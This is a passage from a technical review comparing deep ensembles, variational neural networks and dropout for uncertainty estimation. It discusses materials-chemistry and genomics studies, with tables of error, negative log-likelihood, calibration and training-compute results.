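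The networks had two hidden layers of 15 units, with 2,642 weights in total for titanium dioxide and 38,105 for the molecules. They are among the smallest networks in any recent comparison. The ensembles had five members, and the variational networks used 20 weight samples. The two variational versions were a mean-field Gaussian trained with local reparameterisation and a radial network. The table gives averages over five seeds, with errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

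| | Deep ensemble | Mean-field | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, root mean squared error | 9 | 39 | 38 |
| NLL | −4.2 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| One fifth of the data, root mean squared error | 291 | 259 | 466 |
| NLL | −3.3 | −0.5 | 58 |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Molecules, root mean squared error | 15.2 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| NLL | −4.3 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
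| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood in all three settings. Its root mean squared error was worse than the mean-field network's in two of them because it made a few very large errors, but its typical error was smaller. With a fifth of the data, the mean absolute error was 35 for the ensemble and 54 for the mean-field network.

The radial network trained on little data had the best calibration error but by far the worst NLL. Its intervals had roughly the right coverage, but they were far too narrow for a few structures with very large errors. An error of ten predicted standard deviations adds 50 to an example's NLL but counts as only one miss in the coverage. The same type of network had an NLL of −2.15 when the training data didn't include forces.

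For deciding which structures need a full calculation, the ranking of the uncertainties matters more than their size. With a fifth of the titanium dioxide data, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.45 for the ensemble and 0.28 for the mean-field network. On the molecules, it was 0.44 for the ensemble and 0.15 for the mean-field network. With all the titanium dioxide data, the two were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.34.

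Farris and colleagues timed the titanium dioxide models on one graphics processor. These are the times with all the data:

| | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total training | Predicting the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4,185 per member | 0.224 per member | 1.30 h | 0.03 s |
| Mean-field | 2,641 | 1.584 | 1.16 h | 0.64 s |
| Radial | 4,254 | 0.767 | 0.91 h | 0.71 s |

The training budgets were therefore close to equal, and in terms of the earlier cost formula, training the mean-field network took as long as 4.5 ordinary runs. With less data, the ensemble took 0.16 hours to train, the mean-field network 0.35 and the radial network 0.10. The ensemble predicted about 21 times as fast as the mean-field network. A factor of four comes from needing a quarter as many passes, and the remaining factor of about five probably comes in part from Pyro, the library that also slowed the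 variational network on embedded processors.

By the rules above, this is one of the better comparisons. It used one architecture, five seeds and similar training budgets. Its main flaw is that the loss functions differed. The ensemble's members minimised root mean squared error and had no variance output, so their disagreement was the only source of uncertainty. The variational networks used a Gaussian likelihood with a tuned noise level. Leaving out the variance output usually worsens NLL, so this difference probably put the ensemble at a disadvantage, but its NLL was still better.

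### Rare classes in genomics

A model's overall score can hide that it saw too few examples of some class. To test whether uncertainty reveals such problems, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained small networks to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA, and to identify cell types from gene activity. They varied one property of the training data at a time and measured the effect on uncertainty, which they calculated as the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability over ten ensemble members or 100 weight samples.

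Two of the experiments concern class imbalance. In the RNA experiment, the researchers left the protein QKI with about 820 training sequences but greatly enlarged the classes for two other proteins. In the cell experiment, they cut the number of erythroblast training examples from 2,673 to 587. The table gives the typical factor by which the uncertainty changed when the model predicted QKI or erythroblasts.

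| | Variational network | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| QKI, now relatively rare | × 23 | ÷ 3.5 or more | × 290 |
| Erythroblasts, now fewer | × 48 | × 2.3 | × 1 |

Only the variational network became clearly more uncertain in both experiments, and it did so with every seed. The ensemble became more confident about all three RNA classes, including QKI.

The ensemble's higher confidence on QKI may not be a fault. The unbalanced RNA training set had 12,392 sequences, compared with about 2,600 in the balanced one, and included as many QKI examples. The extra examples of the other two proteins may help a model distinguish QKI from them. The higher confidence would be wrong only if the predictions for QKI had not improved enough to justify it. A separate NLL for each class could test this, but the size of the uncertainty alone cannot. The cell experiment is a cleaner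 test because it removed information about the class, and there the ensemble's uncertainty rose, as it should, but only slightly.

The methods differed less in other experiments. After the researchers swapped half the labels between two classes of DNA-binding protein, all three methods became more uncertain about those classes than about the rest, and dropout did so most selectively. When models trained on human RNA received coronavirus sequences, the area under the ROC curve for telling the two apart was 0.87 for the variational network, 0.84 for the ensemble and 0.89 for dropout.

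Despite its advantage, the variational network trained less reliably than the ensemble. When each RNA sequence could bind several proteins, its accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.95 with four seeds but 0.65 with the fifth. On the unbalanced version of that task, two of the five seeds gave 0.67 and 0.79, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the others. The ensemble's accuracy varied by less than 0.03 across seeds. The variational network's NLLs were also worst in the failed runs, although on the cell data it had the best NLL and Brier score of the three methods.

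Saran and colleagues trained each method until it reached similar accuracy, rather than giving both the same compute budget. This suits their question about uncertainty but hides the difference in compute. The variational networks trained for up to 1,000 epochs. An ordinary network usually trained for up to 50, so a ten-member ensemble needed at most 500 in total. If Flipout doubles the work per epoch, one variational run could take up to four times as much compute as the whole ensemble. Variational training was also sensitive to the optimiser and learning rate, so its full compute includes the search for good settings and any failed seeds.

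They reported all five seeds partly because Zhan and colleagues, also in 2026, found that rankings of Bayesian methods change from one dataset to another and that scores from a single seed are unreliable. Deep ensembles were among the methods most affected. Stable accuracy in one study therefore doesn't justify testing an ensemble only once.

### Why the results disagree

The comparisons differ on several of the rules at once:

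| | Same network? | Passes, ensemble and variational | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashukha and colleagues | Yes | Equal numbers, up to 50 or 100 | None |
| Ovadia and colleagues, digits | Yes | 10 and 300 | Rotated or moved images |
| Ovadia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | No | 10 and 128 | Damaged images |
| Farris and colleagues | Yes, with different losses | 5 and 20 | Fewer training examples |
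| Saran and colleagues | Nearly | 10 and 100 | Rare classes, wrong labels, new species |

Network size helps explain when variational training needs special measures, but it is less useful for explaining which method performs better. Ovadia and colleagues trained a variational LeNet without such measures, but they had to rebuild the ResNet-20 and made only the last layer of the ResNet-50 variational. Ashukha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with variational layers throughout, but they started from a trained network and gave most of the KL term a very small weight. If the KL term and the gradient noise grow with the number of weights, larger networks should need more help. But even with the tiny networks that Farris and colleagues used, the ensembles had the better NLL.

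The titanium dioxide results suggest that the mean-field network did worse partly because of its training. If five equally good networks had independent errors, averaging them would divide the root mean squared error by √5, or about 2.2. The ensemble's error was 4.3 times smaller than the mean-field network's, so a factor of about 1.9 must come from better individual networks. A mean-field Gaussian with very small standard deviations could have imitated any one of these networks, so that form of distribution did not force the worse result. Either a worse fit had a higher ELBO, or the optimiser stopped before reaching a better fit.

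Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials does not remove this problem, because a trial can take much longer for one method than for the other. Farris and colleagues describe a search of 60 trials with 3,000 epochs each. At the speeds of their final settings, a full search would take about 79 hours for the mean-field network and 11 for one ensemble member. Either finished system takes little more than an hour to train. If both methods had the same number of tuning hours, an engineer would try far fewer settings for the variational network.

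The results also depend on the optimiser used to train the variational networks. The four studies in the table used forms of Bayes by Backprop, and their networks might have done better with IVON.

The studies disagree less when they are compared on the same kind of score. On negative log-likelihood (NLL), the ensemble won on photographs, advertisements and molecules, while the variational network won on cell types. The strongest results for variational networks in genomics measure how much the uncertainty changes when the data change. An uncertainty estimate that changes 48-fold may still be too small or too large afterwards. A large change is enough to find a neglected class, but if a decision requires predictions made with probability 0.9 to be right nine times in ten, the methods need to be compared on a proper scoring rule such as NLL.

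The ranking also depends on the kind of shift. Ensembles did well on damaged images, where the damage often affects features that separately trained networks use differently, so disagreement between members is informative. With a rare class, every member trains on the same few examples, and all of them may fit those examples confidently. A variational network's objective depends explicitly on the number of examples, and the fewer a class has, the less they can narrow the weight distributions it depends on. This would explain the variational network's stronger response to the missing erythroblasts, although nobody has tested the explanation by varying the KL weight in that experiment. Results on shifted images therefore don't show how either method will handle a class with too few examples. An engineer can test this by removing most of one class from the training set, retraining both methods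 and comparing their NLL on that class.
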